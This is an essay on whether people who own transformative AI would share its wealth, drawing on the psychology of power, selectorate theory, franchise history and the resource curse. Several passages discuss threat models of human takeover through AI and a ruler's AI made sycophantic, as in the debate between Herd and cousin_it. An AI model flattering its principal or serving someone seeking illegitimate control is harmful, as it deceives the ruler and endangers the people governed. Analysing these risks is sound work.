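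This overstates the safety of having many owners, because they may come from the same industry and share its attitudes. Each may also wait for the others to give. Forethought calls something a moral public good if many people want it to exist for moral reasons, regardless of who pays. Each of them would prefer that somebody else paid. In the example above, dividing the $100 trillion equally among 10 billion people doesn't help by itself. They spend $4 trillion on basics, $96 trillion on copies of themselves and nothing on the shared good. If they can all agree to contribute, everyone gives a dollar for each dollar one person gives, which adds up to $10 billion, and they spend $99 trillion on the shared good.

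In several other versions, where people's selfish wants can be satisfied, a sole ruler gives more than many people who can't coordinate, because one person runs out of selfish uses for the money sooner than billions do. In most of these versions, many people who can coordinate give the most. Forethought looked for voluntary ways to get everyone to contribute and found that each left people with a reason to let others pay. It concluded that governments able to tax are the best method currently available. A very large fortune may make giving painless, but dividing it among several owners reliably increases giving only if something can make them all contribute.

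### Whom the owner would rather help

Even the most altruistic owner in the table could give away 99.9% and leave people now alive with nothing. Someone whose concern for others doesn't weaken as they give more has reason to look for whatever does the most good per dollar. They might decide that this is creating new digital minds, which could be happier than humans and cost far less to support. Other owners might prefer to give to their descendants, their religion or wild animals.

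However, existing people are few and their needs are limited. Paying 8 billion people $40,000 a year would cost $320 trillion. That is about three times the present world economy, but roughly three millionths of an economy a million times larger. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an owner who is unsure which moral view is right should give some weight to each, and could then satisfy the less demanding ones with very little of their wealth. They also think people exposed to the risks of building superintelligence deserve a share of the benefits, whether or not they agreed to take part.

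This reply works only if the owner has some special concern for existing people. A strict maximiser would instead give those three millionths of the economy to digital minds, because it could support a great many of them. The cost also stays limited only if the number of claimants is limited. Digital minds could copy themselves quickly, and Bostrom and colleagues warn that a guarantee for every new mind would collapse unless somebody controlled how many minds people could create.

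### Comfort that someone can withdraw

Even if everyone received a generous income from an owner who meant to keep paying it, the philosopher Philip Pettit would object. He belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. On this view, a slave with a kind master is not free, because the master could stop being kind. In *A Republican Right to a Basic Income?* (2007), Pettit applies this idea to income and argues that people who depend on others' goodwill are easier to dominate. Elsewhere he describes someone who badly needs a rich benefactor's help, and who therefore won't complain about petty interference and will do whatever they can to placate the benefactor.

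Alexander partly agrees, since he treats rule by a tiny group as a serious threat to freedom and democracy, and denies only that it would make people poor. But the two problems are hard to separate, because an owner who pays everyone's income can stop paying a journalist or an opposition candidate. The owner would have little reason to do this to save three millionths of a fortune, but might well do it to get obedience.

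Pettit's remedy is an unconditional basic income that people hold as a right. As the political theorist Robert Taylor explains in a summary for HistPhil (2019), republicans dislike ordinary welfare programmes because these can replace the rich benefactor's discretion with an official's. A payment with no conditions leaves the official nothing to decide. Taylor's own remedy, set out in *Donation without Domination* (2018), is for the state to regulate and subsidise many competing private providers of aid, so that no single donor has arbitrary power over the poor. Both proposals need a state that the owner can't overrule, and Taylor's also needs several donors.

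An owner could make recipients less dependent by giving them capital instead of income. At a 5% return, $800,000 yields $40,000 a year, so endowing 8 billion people would take $6.4 quadrillion, which is worth the same as promising them the income forever. The recipients would still need courts to protect their property, but they would no longer need the owner's goodwill. They might sell too cheaply, as many Russians did after the Soviet collapse, when the state gave them shares in its companies. Within about a decade, a few people controlled those companies. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* therefore proposes shares of space resources that nobody may sell or use as collateral. If an owner would happily pay the income but refused to give up capital on those terms, the reason would probably be to keep the power to stop paying.

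## The dispute over whether power corrupts, reveals or improves people

An owner who could cut off everyone's income might never do it. Whether they would depends on their character, and people disagree about what power does to character.

The historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely". If he was right, holding enormous power would make a decent person less decent. In the same letter he wrote that "great men are almost always bad men", which is a slightly different claim, since they could have been bad before they became great.

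Wei Dai asks why people say that power corrupts rather than that it reveals. He suspects that altruism is a mask. On this view, people evolved to follow the local morality because doing so helps them gain power, and they drop the mask once they have enough. His example is Mao Zedong, whom people thought a sincere idealist when he was young. The early Chinese Communist Party also seemed to want to learn about democracy and freedom from the West. Given what Mao and the party did with power, Dai finds it hard to believe that their earlier altruism was real.

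However, a sincere idealist corrupted by power would have left much the same record as a hypocrite. To tell which Mao was, we would need to know what he privately wanted before 1949. The impressions of people who met him don't settle that, because a good mask would have fooled them. One reader replied to Dai that only part of morality works like a mask. People keep up appearances for advantage, but they also feel empathy, and they avoid some acts because they don't want to be the sort of person who does them. Those motives could survive in someone who no longer had to impress anybody. But people mostly feel empathy for those around them, so it might not do much for billions of strangers.

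Seth Herd, who writes about making AI safe, argued in 2026 that secure power would improve most people. He blames fear and rivalry for much of past rulers' cruelty, and a ruler whom nobody could threaten would have neither.

Tom Davidson puts more weight on who gets power. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), he argues that people vary enormously in how kind they are, and that someone willing to seize control of the world probably has "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). Such a person might rule badly even if power didn't change them.

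The four claims lead to different predictions:

| Claim | An ordinary person who gains power | The same person after twenty years | If nobody could ever remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power corrupts | Decent at first | Worse | Worse still |
| Power reveals | Shows their real motives once it is safe | Much as in the first year | Has no reason left to pretend |
| Secure power improves | May be harsh while rivals remain | Better, if the rivals are gone | Better |
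| Selection matters most | As decent as before | As decent as before | Depends on who they were |

### Why security might make rulers kinder

Herd starts from the claims that most people wish others more good than harm, and that circumstances shape how people behave and, over many years, what they are like. Rulers have always lived in bad circumstances. Most monarchs who lost power risked death or torture for themselves and their families. They also needed their subjects' labour, and their advisers had strong reasons to flatter them. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would face none of these pressures and could reflect for centuries. Herd expects a mostly decent person to become better under those conditions.

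Herd uses Russian serfdom as an example. Freeing the serfs would have impoverished the nobles, and some of the worst abuses seem to have happened when a noble was close to ruin and demanded more from the serfs. Deliberate sadism seems to have been rare. Herd concludes that the nobles cared about their serfs a little, but not enough to lose money for them, and that people like them would be generous if generosity cost almost nothing. He says that everything he knows about the period came from asking AI models, so the example is more useful as an illustration of his idea than as evidence for it.

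Herd also blames bad information for many of the deaths under dictators. He estimates that famines caused by mismanagement killed at least ten times as many people as malice did. In one case, a regional party chief promised the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that production suffered for years. An honest superintelligence would have warned Khrushchev. But rulers are partly responsible for their own ignorance. Mao's officials lied to him, but he also dismissed his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the Great Leap Forward in 1959, and the famine continued.

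Herd gives a 90 to 99% chance of good or very good results if one person controls a superintelligence for as long as they like, and a 1 to 10% chance of very bad ones. He stresses that these are guesses. On these numbers, a merely indifferent ruler is very unlikely, partly because Herd counts some futures as good that other people might not. For example, he would call it fairly good if a ruler made traditional values permanent and everyone was happy. That is close to the outcome in which people live comfortably but have no say in how they are governed, so someone who values self-government could accept all of Herd's claims about psychology and still think a bad outcome much more likely than he does.

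### How much selection could matter

Herd accepts that malevolent people reach powerful positions more often than others do. He thinks they make up less than 1% of humanity. Suppose the figure is exactly 1%, and that a malevolent person is k times as likely as anyone else to end up in control. The chance that the person in control is malevolent is then

0.01k / (0.01k + 0.99).

This is about 9% if k is 10, and 50% if k is 100. Herd's upper estimate of 10% corresponds to a k of about 11. Nobody has measured k for a contest to control the world, and Davidson's argument doesn't rule out a value far above 11.

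The answer may also depend on how someone gets power. Davidson writes about people who seize it, but a founder whose company happens to build the best AI may have needed technical foresight more than ruthlessness. Herd points out that people often rise because others trust them. Davidson observes that willingness to seize power depends more on respect for law and other people's freedom than on long-term goals, so someone who seizes power could have fairly good plans for the world and still be willing to break any rule to carry them out.

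Like Hadshar, Davidson concedes that a ruler whose power was secure might behave better, because people with dark-triad traits often treat others badly only to get something. Sadists and people who want revenge are exceptions, because they want the suffering itself.

Selection and corruption could also work together. According to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, Nicole Mead and her colleagues found that giving people power made them feel more entitled and more willing to exploit others, and that the danger came from the people who wanted power most. If that holds outside the laboratory, the people who compete hardest for control of a technology are also the ones control would corrupt most.

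### Complacency, flattery and the wish for admiration

One critic of Herd argues that comfort makes people complacent. People often improve morally through hard work and unpleasant emotions, but they seldom choose either when something more enjoyable is available. The critic imagines a three-year-old who has every wish granted by an AI and faces difficulties only on request. Such a child seems unlikely to grow into a wise adult, and an adult ruler might not do much better.

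The critic thinks Herd implicitly assumes a small, constant chance each day that the ruler will ask for help in becoming wiser. If that chance were 1 in 10,000, the ruler would have a 97% chance of asking within a century. But the ruler might first ask for a change that prevents them from ever making the wise request, such as the removal of all their curiosity. If the daily chance of such a change were d and the daily chance of the wise request were e, the wise request would come first with probability e/(e + d). If the two were equally likely, that probability would be only 50%, however long the ruler lived. So an unlimited lifespan helps Herd's case only if decisions that close off further change are much rarer than good ones.

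Herd replied that nobody has to change their values. A ruler who even slightly prefers people to be happy rather than suffer can tell the AI to make everyone's life better. This answers the critic but weakens Herd's thesis, because the argument no longer depends on power improving anyone. It relies on the ruler's initial goodwill and on generosity requiring little sacrifice, which is the abundance view.

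The pseudonymous writer cousin_it, who debated Herd, doubts that a ruler would accept honest advice. Rulers have always wanted yes-men, and cousin_it cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict the government's actions. With a flattering AI, a ruler could lose touch with reality and come to think of other people as less important or less real. Herd thinks a superintelligence would flatter only on request. Ordinary self-deception is mostly unconscious, but a ruler would remember telling the AI to soften its criticism, and Herd thinks the sort of person who seizes power would despise that as weakness. But he also concedes that people avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this tendency will lead rulers to tell their AI to be sycophantic, so he can't take for granted that a ruler will have an honest adviser.

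Another reader pointed out that many people today are physically safe and still worry about what others think of them. A dictator might therefore control culture to stay admired. Herd agrees that this concern is real but considers it much milder than the fear that rebels will torture one's family. He adds that the simplest way to be popular is to make people's lives better. Herd also thinks it needn't be very harmful in itself if the ruler instead had the AI engineer everyone's admiration. Many people would disagree, since subjects engineered to admire the ruler could never object to anything else the ruler did.

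Some experiments suggest that this reader's worry deserves more weight than Herd gives it. Adam Galinsky, Nathanael Fast and Nir Halevy randomly gave students high-status or low-status roles in a business exercise and concluded that people with power but little status can end up belittling those under them (Kellogg School of Management, 2011). This supports Herd's view that insecurity makes people cruel, but a superintelligence would make a ruler safe without necessarily making them respected. Someone who took power by force could have total power and little status.

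People may also enjoy power for its own sake. *Preferences for power* describes a game in which a substantial fraction of players accepted less money to decide what happened to others, even though this brought them no other benefit. In *Incumbency, Generosity and the Valuation of Power*, Foster, Nagler and Thornton (2021) let players trade the role of dividing a sum of money. Holding the role made players value it more, although the effect was weaker among those who had divided the money generously. These experiments give some support to Drexler's worry about owners who want power over other people. Herd expects that a secure ruler would not commit in advance to any course of action, because that would mean giving up freedom. He sees this as good news because it leaves the ruler free to improve, but it also means that nobody could hold the ruler to a promise to share.

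### One secure ruler or many rivals

Herd concludes from his argument that one secure ruler may be safer than many people with powerful AI. If many people had AI that could invent weapons and build still better AI, the most vicious of them might strike first and win. Preventing this would require watching everybody, and whoever did the watching would hold the concentrated power that spreading AI was meant to avoid. Herd would prefer a small cooperative group to one person. If each of five people independently had a 10% chance of being malevolent and they decided by majority vote, the chance of a malevolent majority would be under 1%. The chance would be higher if the same selection process had produced all five.

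cousin_it replies that defences improve along with weapons. Somebody's AI could cure a virus that somebody else made in a basement, and a large state with better AI could detect bigger weapons. He also argues that spreading power to the people it affects has usually turned out well, as when the famines that had killed many millions in British India ended after independence. Even if Herd is right about the danger of proliferation, his solution gives up the means of correcting a bad choice of ruler. Both of them would rather see nobody build such AI, or see it follow human morality instead of one person's orders.

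### Experiments that give people power

*Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) describes one of the earliest experiments on this question, which the psychologist David Kipnis ran in 1972. Kipnis had 28 business students supervise a worker remotely in a simulated task. He told half of them that they could use powers such as raising or cutting pay and transferring workers. Those students relied on persuasion in only 32 of their 198 attempts to influence the worker, or 16%. The other students relied on it every time because they had nothing else to use.

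Students with power rated the workers lower than the other students did, and were only about a third as likely to credit the workers' effort to the workers' own motivation. When Kipnis asked whether they would like to meet the worker for a coffee or a coke, 5 of the 14 students with power (35%) said yes, compared with 11 of the 14 others (79%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. A manager who can pay or punish somebody may conclude that the person worked only because of the pay and punishment, and so think less of them. An owner on whom everyone depended could make the same mistake by attributing people's gratitude to their dependence.

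Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, used real money. From 478 business students at a Swiss university, they randomly chose 162 leaders, each of whom divided points between themselves and either one or three followers. By default the leader got 220 points and each follower 190. A leader could give up 10 points to help the followers, or gain 50 by taking 60 from them, which left the group as a whole worse off. Some leaders had a fourth option, which was to gain 150 by taking 180. The chance that a leader chose one of the selfish options rose with both kinds of power:

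| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Without the fourth option | 39% | 61% |
| With the fourth option | 59% | 78% |

Bendahan and colleagues concluded that power corrupts, but the result fits Dai's claim equally well, because leaders could have had the same values in all four conditions and still have chosen differently. With three followers, the 60 points came to only 20 from each person, so a leader who disliked hurting one person badly might not have minded taking a little from three. The fourth option also tripled the reward for selfishness.

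Their second experiment followed 168 leaders over 15 rounds, in three stages of five. Beforehand, they asked participants what a responsible leader would do, and only 3% picked the selfish option. They then gave 72 leaders two more followers in the second stage and the very selfish option in the third. The estimated chance that one of these leaders would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% in the first stage to 25% in the second and 39% in the third. Among leaders who got no extra power, it stayed between 13% and 15%. In the simplest model, the standardised effect of power on the growth of selfish choices was 0.54, which is large for this kind of research.

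These leaders also broke their own standards. Among leaders who had not called the selfish option responsible, 47% of those without extra power avoided it throughout the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with more power. However, most of the increase in selfish choices came in the third stage, along with the larger reward. The increase after the extra followers arrived was not quite statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that many people abandon their principles when the reward is large enough, but it is weaker evidence on whether having power had changed them.

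Leaders who scored high on honesty in a personality test made fewer selfish choices at first, but power increased their selfishness as much as it did that of other leaders. This effect was more than twice as strong in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone.

DeCelles and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about character in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), which combined a survey of working adults with a laboratory experiment. They measured moral identity, which is how important being moral is to a person's sense of self. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, participants in the experiment took lottery points from a shared pot, knowing that the lottery would be cancelled if the pot ran out. Those who had just written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those prompted to think of themselves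 as powerful, people with a weak moral identity took 7.5 points and people with a strong one took 5.5.

This result fits a less cynical version of "power reveals", in which power exposes kindness as well as selfishness. It also shows why averages can mislead, since a group with equal numbers of both kinds of people would have taken an average of 6.5 points with or without power. The result is hard to reconcile with Bendahan and colleagues' finding that honesty gave leaders no protection. The two teams measured different traits, and DeCelles and colleagues had people think about power instead of giving them any. Bendahan and colleagues warn that this method can hint at the answer the researchers expect.

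### Reviews and failed replications

The largest review is *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), in which Tyler Sabey and colleagues combined 1,712 results from 432 manuscripts, covering almost 270,000 people. They found that people with power pay more attention to rewards, feel better and act with less restraint, and that power affects behaviour mostly through emotion. In *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), Sabey told the W. P. Carey School of Business that "power is like caffeine", because it strengthens whatever would normally be there. Powerful people are more likely to help others and speak up, but also to be aggressive or sexually harass someone. These findings don't establish whether an owner of advanced technology would share its benefits or entrench themselves.

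A narrower review, *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024), pooled 106 results from 48 papers and 14,871 people. Making people feel powerful for a short time had no significant overall effect on how much they helped others, though the effect varied with how visible the help was to other people. This is evidence against the idea that briefly feeling powerful makes the average person selfish, but power could still affect different people in opposite ways that cancel out, as in the lottery experiment.

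Some findings have not held up. *When those who know do share* describes three experiments on whether people with power keep important information from their group. The correlation was 0.24 in the first, 0.14 in the second and 0.09 in the third, and the second was already too small to distinguish from chance. The field's best-known failed finding is that standing in an expansive pose changes people's hormones and makes them take more risks, but this matters little here because posing doesn't give people power over others.

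None of the experts MacLellan asked knew of a published replication of Kipnis's study. MacLellan's own small pilot, an undergraduate thesis, did not reproduce the original result. Participants who had formal powers used them in only 1 of 16 attempts to lead. Sixteen attempts are too few to overturn Kipnis's result, though the original study was also too small to rely on.

Other famous results are doubtful for different reasons. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* describes experiments from 2010 in which powerful people condemned cheating more than powerless people did, but also cheated more. The pattern reversed when people thought their power was illegitimate, which would be encouraging if it applied to people who seize power. But one of the researchers, Diederik Stapel, later admitted inventing data for other papers, so the finding needs independent confirmation. In the Stanford prison experiment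 of 1971, Philip Zimbardo randomly made students guards or prisoners, and had to stop after six days because the guards were abusing the prisoners. Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* objects that a small group of young men can't represent the range of human personality. The guards may also have been behaving as they thought prison guards were supposed to.

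### What laboratories leave out, and what rulers add

Even a perfectly reliable experiment would be weak evidence of how someone who controlled a superintelligence would behave. In Bendahan and colleagues' second study, leaders earned an average of $59. They couldn't ruin anybody and knew they would soon be students again. If power corrupts slowly, through years of flattery and getting one's way, an hour-long experiment won't detect it. Herd's claim is even harder to test, because no laboratory can make someone feel safe for life.

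It is especially hard to test whether people hide their real character, because participants know that researchers will see what they choose. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game*, showed 140 people either a film meant to arouse their desire for power or a nature documentary. They then asked each person to share money with a girl in need, either in front of the experimenter or in a sealed envelope. Whether the desire for power increased giving depended on whether somebody was watching. An owner with nobody to impress would be like the participants who used envelopes, except that no researcher would later see how much the owner shared.

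Random assignment lets researchers separate the effects of power from the traits of people who seek it, but only by removing selection from the experiment. A result that holds for students given power at random could badly underestimate what happens when people compete for it.

Evidence from rulers who held power for decades avoids most of these problems but has others. Cruelty may help rulers keep power, so those who lasted longest may be crueller than average even if time in power changed none of them. Every ruler so far has also been mortal and could be overthrown, so this evidence can't refute Herd's claim about perfect security.

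Inherited power is more useful evidence because selection has less effect on who holds it. Russian nobles mostly got their serfs by birth, so we have no strong reason to think they were born unusually cruel, but they still kept other people in bondage for generations. This counts against the hope that choosing decent owners would be enough, although Herd can still reply that freeing the serfs was expensive.

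cousin_it's example of King Leopold II holds even more constant. Leopold was good to the Belgians while his regime in the Congo treated people horribly in order to get rubber. It was the same man in the same years, so neither his temperament nor his time in power can explain the difference. Herd would say that Leopold wanted the money, and that a ruler with a superintelligence would have no need of anybody's rubber. But Leopold could have used more of the Belgians' money too. The Belgians had a constitution and a parliament to protect them from him, and the Congolese had neither.

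## The case that owners share only with people they need

Unlike the Congolese, the Belgians could refuse to give Leopold money. Some writers think this kind of difference explains most of the sharing powerful people have done. In their view, rulers and employers shared with people whose work, taxes, votes or military service they needed, and mostly ignored everyone else. If that is right, an owner's wealth and character matter less than how many people could hurt the owner by withdrawing their help. That number could fall close to zero once machines provide the help.

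### How many supporters a ruler needs

The most exact version of this idea is selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed with several colleagues. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, divide a country into four groups, each inside the one before: the residents, the selectorate (residents with a real say in who leads), the winning coalition (the people whose support a ruler must keep to stay in power) and the ruler. They assume rulers want above all to keep power, and then to control as much money as possible.

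A ruler can buy support with private goods, such as cash or government jobs, which go only to members of the ruler's coalition. The total cost of these goods grows with the size of the coalition. Public goods, such as clean water or honest courts, benefit every resident, and their cost doesn't depend on how many supporters the ruler needs.

Suppose a ruler has a budget of 100, enough to pay for a public good worth 1 to each resident. A ruler who depends on a coalition of 10 supporters could instead pay them 10 each, which they would much prefer. Members of a coalition of 50 would get 2 each and would also prefer the money. The public good is worth more to each member than the payment only if the coalition has more than 100 members. In a country of 10,000 people, the public good would be worth 10,000 in total, a hundred times its cost. A ruler with 10 supporters would still turn it down, because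 the other 9,990 people can't remove the ruler.

The ruler doesn't have to spend the whole budget on supporters, either. A rival could offer the 10 supporters the entire budget of 100, or 10 each, to change sides. But the rival can't credibly promise to keep them afterwards, because new rulers replace early allies with people they like better. If the selectorate has 1,000 members, a defector has only a 1% chance of a lasting place in the new coalition. If supporters also value next year's rewards at 90% of this year's, the current ruler can match the rival's offer by paying each of them about 1 a year, and keep roughly 90. If the selectorate had only 20 members, a defector would have a 50% chance of staying, and the ruler would have to pay supporters a total of about 18 a year instead of 10.

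Public goods are less useful for securing this kind of loyalty, because a defector would still have clean water under the next ruler. In the full theory, the coalition therefore has to be well above 100 before the ruler switches to public goods, and the calculation is the same whether or not the ruler is kind.

People in democracies live about 14 years longer than people under despots, according to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, but democracies also tend to be richer, so this is weak evidence for the theory. A comparison within one country partly avoids this problem. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found in *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance* that districts where the president needed fewer supporters got more maize vouchers and road construction, while districts where he needed more got better health care and more electricity in homes.

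### Why elites gave poor people the vote

If rulers do so well with small coalitions, why did any of them agree to a larger one? Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that European elites gave more people the vote because they had no other way to make a believable promise.

In their model, the poor can overthrow the rich, but a revolt is worth the damage only in certain years, such as after a lost war or during a slump. In those years the rich can calm the poor with money, but the poor know that the rich will have no reason to keep paying once the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because they can then set taxes in quiet years too.

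In an invented example, a poor person earns 10 a year, the highest workable tax on the rich would raise this to 15, and a revolution would give the person 13 a year permanently. As before, people value next year's income at 90% of this year's. If one year in ten is dangerous and the rich pay only in those years, the poor person's income is worth about as much as a steady 11. That is less than 13, so the poor revolt. Giving them the vote would prevent the revolt, because they would then get 15 every year. But if eight years in ten are dangerous, payments in those years alone make the person's income worth about 14, and the rich can keep all the political power as long as they pay.

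Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rich give the vote to people who can threaten them only now and then, because people who can threaten them constantly can get a share of the wealth without it. They use this to explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, got an early welfare state under Bismarck but no real democracy until after the First World War.

The British record fits this account fairly well. Parliament extended the vote in 1832 after two decades of riots. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." The next big reform, in 1867, followed a slump and rioting in Hyde Park, and raised the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Over the next sixty years, taxes grew from 8% of national product to 19%.

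Acemoglu and Robinson accept that votes for women in Britain were different. They give most of the credit to changed attitudes, since the suffragettes set off bombs but never seriously threatened a revolution. They argue that values could matter more in this case because women's votes did not move much money from rich to poor. This case is awkward for the view that the powerful share only when they must. It fits the abundance view better, because the men who already had the vote lost little by extending it.

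Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that the British elite had reasons to widen the vote even without a threat. When few people could vote, politicians won elections by giving favours to the swing voters among them, and the rest of the elite got nothing. With more voters, favours became too expensive and politicians had to offer things that benefited everyone. This resembles selectorate theory, except that members of the elite choose the larger coalition themselves.

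They wanted public goods because the cities were filthy. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832, and it spread from the poor districts of London to the rich ones. The health of the rich therefore depended on the health of the poor, whether or not the rich needed their labour. The spending figures support Lizzeri and Persico. Aid to the poor fell from 2% of national income in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century, when we would expect it to rise if the rich were buying off revolutionaries. Local governments, which built the sewers and water systems, went from 17% of public spending in 1790 to 41% in 1890. However, direct payments to the poor did rise after the 1890s, and Lizzeri and Persico think their explanation can be true alongside the threat of revolution. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* suggests another motive, that the Whigs who passed the 1832 reform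 mainly wanted to restrain the executive.

Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, doubts that rulers usually chose democracy for any of these reasons. He examined every democratisation from 1800 to 2015. Depending on how he defined democracy, between 22% and 39% of cases fitted at least one theory in which rulers shared power on purpose to prevent a revolution, persuade people to fight a war or gain some other advantage. Rulers' mistakes contributed in 67% to 85% of cases. For example, Augusto Pinochet of Chile lost a vote he had expected to win, and Leopoldo Galtieri of Argentina started a war and lost it.

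Treisman's findings count against the claim that elites made a shrewd bargain, but not against the broader claim that rulers depend on other people. Rulers like Galtieri lost power after losing a war because colleagues deserted them and rivals could gather support. A ruler whose soldiers and officials were machines could survive more blunders, and might also make fewer. An honest superintelligence, which Herd hoped would warn rulers about famines, would also warn them not to hold a referendum they were going to lose.

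There is better evidence that threats make reform more likely, whatever the reason. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues found that between 1820 and 1938, a revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with 75% higher odds of voting reform in neighbouring countries. In sub-Saharan Africa, they used droughts to isolate the effect of riots, and estimated that drought-driven riots raised the chance of a move towards democracy by about 17 percentage points. That estimate would be too high if droughts also weakened governments directly. They also concluded that British reformers would not have won their parliamentary majority in 1831 without the previous year's rural riots.

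The economist Roger Congleton, whom Aidt and colleagues quote, points out that many large demonstrations led to no reform, and that governments passed almost all the reforms under their existing constitutions. Treisman found that unrest was common before democratisation, but that few cases fitted the rest of Acemoglu and Robinson's account. It seems safe to say that frightened elites gave way more often than comfortable ones, but it is less certain that they did so to commit themselves to future redistribution.

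### Rulers who live off oil

Rulers who sell oil depend less on taxpayers, so studying them is a way to test what happens when that dependence weakens. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith reason that freedom of speech, a free press and the right to meet make people more productive, which brings in more tax, but also make it easier to organise a revolt. Suppressing these freedoms therefore loses money for a ruler who relies on taxes, and much less for one who has oil or foreign aid.

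They compared about a hundred countries from 1972 to 1994. Where unrest was growing and the ruler needed very few supporters, extra oil or aid income worth 10% of the economy was associated with a drop in these freedoms of about a fifth of a standard deviation five years later. That is a modest effect, and they found none where rulers needed many supporters. Measures of health depended much less on oil and aid. Oil seems to have reduced people's political freedom more than their physical welfare, which looks more like Hadshar's country where people are comfortable but have no say than like neglect.

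Political scientists disagree about whether oil causes any of this. Bad institutions might keep a country undemocratic and also prevent it from developing any industry except oil, which would make oil look like the cause. To address this problem, Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed each country over a long period. They found no pattern of countries becoming less democratic as they came to rely more on oil or minerals. In the published version (2011), they argue that earlier studies covered too few years and mistook lasting differences between countries for effects of oil.

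Michael Ross, one of the main defenders of the link between oil and dictatorship, responded to Haber and Menaldo in *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2012). He and Andersen reanalyzed the same data, which begin in 1800, and argued that the relationship had changed. Foreign companies took much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when governments in many developing countries took control of it. Only after that, they argue, did oil make transitions to democracy less likely. If so, Haber and Menaldo averaged a recent effect with a long period in which rulers weren't getting the money. This explanation fits the view that dependence matters, because income from oil, rather than oil in the ground, should free a ruler from taxpayers. But it leaves only a few decades of evidence for the oil curse.

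Oil income also has very different results in different dictatorships. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) borrows a comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births to 9, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Oil freed Oman's ruler from depending on taxpayers, but Eibl and Hertog think he spent more on his people because he still faced a credible threat of revolt. The two rulers may also just have had different characters, and one pair of countries can't rule that out.

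Norway is the usual example of a country that shared its oil money well. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. But Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil, and according to the economist Steinar Holden, it already had working courts, an active press and a civil service with little corruption. Its politicians could not keep the money for themselves without losing the next election.

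However, Drago and Laine put oil's share of Norwegian state revenue at about 30%, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia. Much of the rest of Norway's revenue comes from people who work. Norway shows that voters can control a large source of income that doesn't depend on their labour, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if almost all of a government's income were of that kind.

### If AI does the work

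Drago and Laine think AI could put every country in the position of an oil state, which they call the intelligence curse. At present, a government that builds schools and roads gets richer because people earn more and pay more tax. If AI did the work, the tax would come from AI companies and their customers, and the government would have no financial reason to educate people, even if many parents still wanted human teachers. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, and Drago and Laine would see it as a warning sign if governments' accounts started to look like Saudi Arabia's.

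Drago and Laine expect the resource curse to be worse with AI than with oil. Oil states still need people to run the wells and fill the army, and they have a reason to develop their citizens' skills because the oil will run out or lose its value. AI removes both the need for people and the reason to develop their skills. In the ancient example Drago and Laine give, bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and once rulers needed them, power spread and inequality fell. An army of drones would again let a small elite dominate without needing ordinary men to fight.

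In his chapter on capital, Laine adds that AI would make money more powerful as well as making labour less powerful. Today, rich people often can't buy the talent they want. Jeff Bezos founded his rocket company, Blue Origin, two years before SpaceX began and gave it more money for most of its history, but SpaceX did far better because of the people it attracted. With AI, anyone who could pay for the computers could run as many copies of a brilliant AI researcher as they liked. Like Trammell and Patel, Laine therefore expects people who are rich when this happens to stay on top permanently, though he is less worried about poverty.

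*The benevolence of the butcher* takes its title from Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. The essay argues that machines have made workers hundreds of times more productive, but factory owners still needed workers because "a thousand times zero is zero". It then describes a scenario in which 10,000 people own all the advanced AI and robots. These owners would not need outside customers, since they could trade land, energy and machines with each other and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. A strike would be useless because nobody would want the labour, and a robot army would fire on a crowd if ordered to.

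These arguments show that owners would lose one reason to share, not that they would refuse. An owner who needs nobody but wishes people mildly well might still support them all, for the reasons Dai and Alexander give. Concluding that owners will share nothing requires a further assumption, either that they have no goodwill or that sharing would mean giving up something they care about. Drago and Laine add the second. They expect countries to compete, so one that spent its AI revenue on a basic income could fall behind one that didn't. This is the reinvestment argument again, and it has the same weakness, which is that the cost might be too small to matter.

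### Whether voters could keep their power

A commenter on *The benevolence of the butcher* objected that the essay misdescribes taxation, because governments collect taxes by force and don't rely on companies to be generous. The commenter also argued that people in a democracy would still have their votes after their labour became worthless, and did not think that workers' large share of national income was the main reason American democracy survives.

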